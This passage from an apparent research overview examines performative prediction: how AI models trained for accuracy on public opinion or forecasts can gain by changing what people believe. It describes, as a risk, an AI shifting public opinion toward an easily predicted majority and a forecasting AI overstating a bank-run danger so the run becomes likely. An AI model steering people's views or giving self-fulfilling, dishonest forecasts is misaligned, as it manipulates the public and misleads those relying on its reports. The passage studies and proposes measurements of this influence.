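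Carroll and colleagues suggest that their framework could also describe the changing preferences of a whole society. The parallels with opinion targets are fairly close. Initial reward resembles matching opinion before release, real-time reward resembles matching current opinion, and natural shifts resemble matching non-users. Treating deliberated opinion as correct is a form of privileged reward. However, training a model to copy opinion shares doesn't reward it for changing them, whereas the AI in these examples gets more reward by changing Bob. A matched model can still lock in old views, but training would favor changing people's minds only if developers added a further goal, such as high user ratings or low error after deployment.

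### The most accurate model chooses the public's opinions

Low error after deployment is not a neutral goal. To find the model that is optimal in the sense used in performative prediction, developers have to compare the opinions the public would hold after the release of each model, and then release the model that makes those opinions easiest to predict.

Suppose private opinion is split 50–50 and the influence weight is a deliberately high 0.6. A model that answers yes half the time leaves the public at 50–50, and the average squared error in predicting one person's answer is 0.25. A model that always answers yes moves the public to 80% in favor, and one that always answers no moves it to 20%, but the error in both cases is only 0.20. Both extreme models are optimal, so the developers' choice between them decides which side gets a large majority.

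With the weight of 0.21 from the persuasion experiments, the effect nearly disappears. The 50–50 model is then optimal for a divided public. If private opinion is 60%, the optimal model answers yes about 64% of the time and shifts public opinion by less than a percentage point.

This fits a general result in *Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022). The paper distinguishes learning, which is fitting a model to existing data, from steering, which is influencing people so that their data suit the company. It proves that a company with little influence on people can gain little accuracy by steering them. The incentive to steer therefore matters most for a model that many people consult and believe.

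### Predictions that don't favor an outcome

In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) study how to reward a forecaster whose predictions affect events. Proper scoring rules give forecasters their best expected score for reporting their true beliefs, but this guarantee assumes that the forecast does not affect the outcome.

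In one of their examples, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. If the AI announces probability p, the true probability becomes

$$f(p) = p - \tfrac{3}{2}\,(p-0.1)(p-0.6)(p-0.9)$$

Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% each make the true probability of a bank run equal to the forecast. But by this formula, a forecast of 100% has the lowest average squared error. It makes the true probability 94.6%, so its error is 0.054, compared with 0.09 for an honest forecast of 10%. An AI trained purely for accuracy would make a bank run likely when it could have kept the probability at 10%, and it would also overstate the danger.

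Special scoring rules can bring the best-scoring forecast as close as desired to an honest one when there are only two outcomes and the forecast's influence has a known limit. These rules are impractical because they penalize errors at some probabilities vastly more than the same errors at others. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no scoring rule can bring the two forecasts this close in general when there are three or more outcomes, as there are in many survey questions.

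Their alternative is to change the training procedure. Ordinary retraining avoids the problem because it treats the latest outcomes as fixed, and some prediction markets avoid it if each trader has little weight. Under suitable conditions, these methods lead to honest or nearly honest forecasts without rewarding the AI for picking one self-fulfilling outcome over another.

The outcome then depends on the starting forecast. In the bank example, repeated updating leads to 10% from any starting forecast below 60%, and to 90% from any above it. A matched model trained this way has no incentive to make the public unanimous, but a chance result in the first poll could still decide which of two possible majorities becomes permanent.

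Oesterheld and colleagues also mention earlier proposals to have an AI predict a world that its forecast can't affect. Matching a model to the opinions of non-users applies roughly the same idea to public opinion, although in practice the model can influence non-users through other people.

### Stability can come cheaply and still be unjust

Farina and Perdomo (2026) make stable predictions easier to find by using a random mixture of models. By their formula, a small model with one adjustable share for each of ten questions would need about 46 deployments to reach an error of 0.01, ignoring constants and smaller factors. They also prove that no method can do much better in the worst case when high accuracy is required. A platform that measures reactions within days could complete 46 deployments in a year or two, but a developer who relied on annual polls would need about 46 years.

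If people's reactions are weak and smooth enough, and the loss function is well behaved, the developer can average the models in the mixture into one stable model. Farina and Perdomo's companion paper extends the guarantee for mixtures to cases where people's responses depend on every model they have used before. This includes people who keep the views they formed with earlier versions, a case the original theory left out.

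However, stability requires only that no other model would fit the resulting data better. In the opening example, a model that matches current opinion is stable at 49% if people keep the views they form, even though the reasons alone would have brought them to 55%. A developer who defends an outcome on the grounds that retraining no longer changes the model has shown only that the model and the public agree.

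### Measuring the influence

To choose among the targets, or even to know whether the choice matters, developers need to know how much the model changes opinion. The measure proposed by Hardt and colleagues, performative power, is

$$P = \sup_{f \in F} \frac{1}{|U|} \sum_{u \in U} \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{dist}\big(z(u),\, z_f(u)\big)\right]$$

Here U is the population, z(u) is person u's current opinion, and z_f(u) is the opinion they would hold if the company took action f, such as releasing a new model. The formula averages the size of the change in opinion over the population, and the supremum (sup) gives the largest such average over all actions in the set F.

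Averaging individual changes reveals shifts that cancel out in a poll. In the earlier example of a public split 60–40, 24 supporters and 24 opponents out of a hundred people hear the opposing case. If a quarter of each 24 change sides, the poll result is still 60–40, but 12 people have changed their answer, so the company's performative power is at least 0.12.

An experiment that tests a single action can give only a lower bound on performative power, since another action might have a larger effect. Hardt and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier study of search advertising. Moving an advertisement from the second position to the first raised its clicks by 0.0048 per display, about 21% of the second position's usual rate. They also stress that performative power is different from harm. A model that persuaded many people to abandon a false belief, for example, would have high performative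 power.

#### Withholding or varying answers at random

The most direct experiment is to withhold the model's answers on certain questions from randomly chosen users and survey everyone later. Those users lose part of the service, and the company has to cooperate. The experiment also needs a large sample. If the model's share is 10 points away from private opinion and the influence weight is 0.21, the two groups will differ by only 2.1 points. Detecting that difference with 80% probability takes about 9,000 survey responses per group. If only one user in five asks about the subject, it takes about 220,000.

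A comparison of opinion shares would still miss the 12 people who changed sides in the example above. Surveying the same people before and after would help, because researchers could check whether more people in the group with access switched sides. Users without access may also ask another company's chatbot, which would make the measured effect too small.

Developers could instead vary the answers, for example by having the model answer yes 50% of the time for one group and 70% for another. With the same influence weight, the groups would differ by 4.2 points, so about 2,200 responses per group would be enough if everyone asked the model. But the developers would knowingly be giving some users answers that don't match the public, which many would consider unacceptable without consent. This design also can't measure the effect of using an assistant at all, since both groups have one.

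The two groups must also receive noticeably different advice, which isn't guaranteed. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) found that on policy questions, advice from Ministral 14B, Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-5.6 Terra largely amplified the user's stated leaning. Grok 4.6 tended to override it, and Claude Sonnet 5 reached no conclusion in 89% of its replies to hypothetical questions. The models' own opinions had the most influence on moral questions. If a model mostly agrees with whoever is asking, changing its target from 50% to 70% might barely change what users read.

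Hardt and colleagues' method for estimating power from individual effects assumes that a change for one person doesn't affect anyone else. But opinions spread through conversation, so an experiment on scattered individuals can miss part of a model's influence. Researchers could assign whole towns to different versions of the model to capture conversations within each town, but they would need many towns, and news and social media would still cross the boundaries.

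Competition can also limit a company's power. In a simple theoretical market, Hardt and colleagues show that two companies offering equivalent services can each end up with no power, while companies that act together can have as much power as a monopoly. Pooling feedback across companies could have an effect similar to acting together, since all their models would push opinion in the same direction.

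#### Following people who don't use the model

A panel of non-users requires no changes to the product, so outside researchers could run one. They would have to pay participants for years and keep replacing those who start using the model. Non-users may also differ from users in age, education or trust in technology, and statistical adjustment can correct only for differences the researchers have measured.

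Indirect influence is harder to remove. Suppose private opinion is 50%, users have moved to 58%, and non-users have moved to 53% after talking with users and reading text that AI helped to write. The influence estimated from the panel is then 5 points instead of 8, and a model matched to the panel starts 3 points too high. This error is likely to grow as the model becomes more popular.

Developers could partly replace the panel by randomly varying the model's answers to measure the influence weight. They can then calculate private opinion from the users' own answers. In the opening example, that gives (49 − 0.4 × 40)/0.6 = 55%. Comparing successive retrained models can also reveal the weight, but only while private opinion stays constant. Both methods give what people would think without the current version. If users have kept views they formed with earlier versions, this differs from what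 they would think if the model had never existed, which a new experiment on the same users can't recover.
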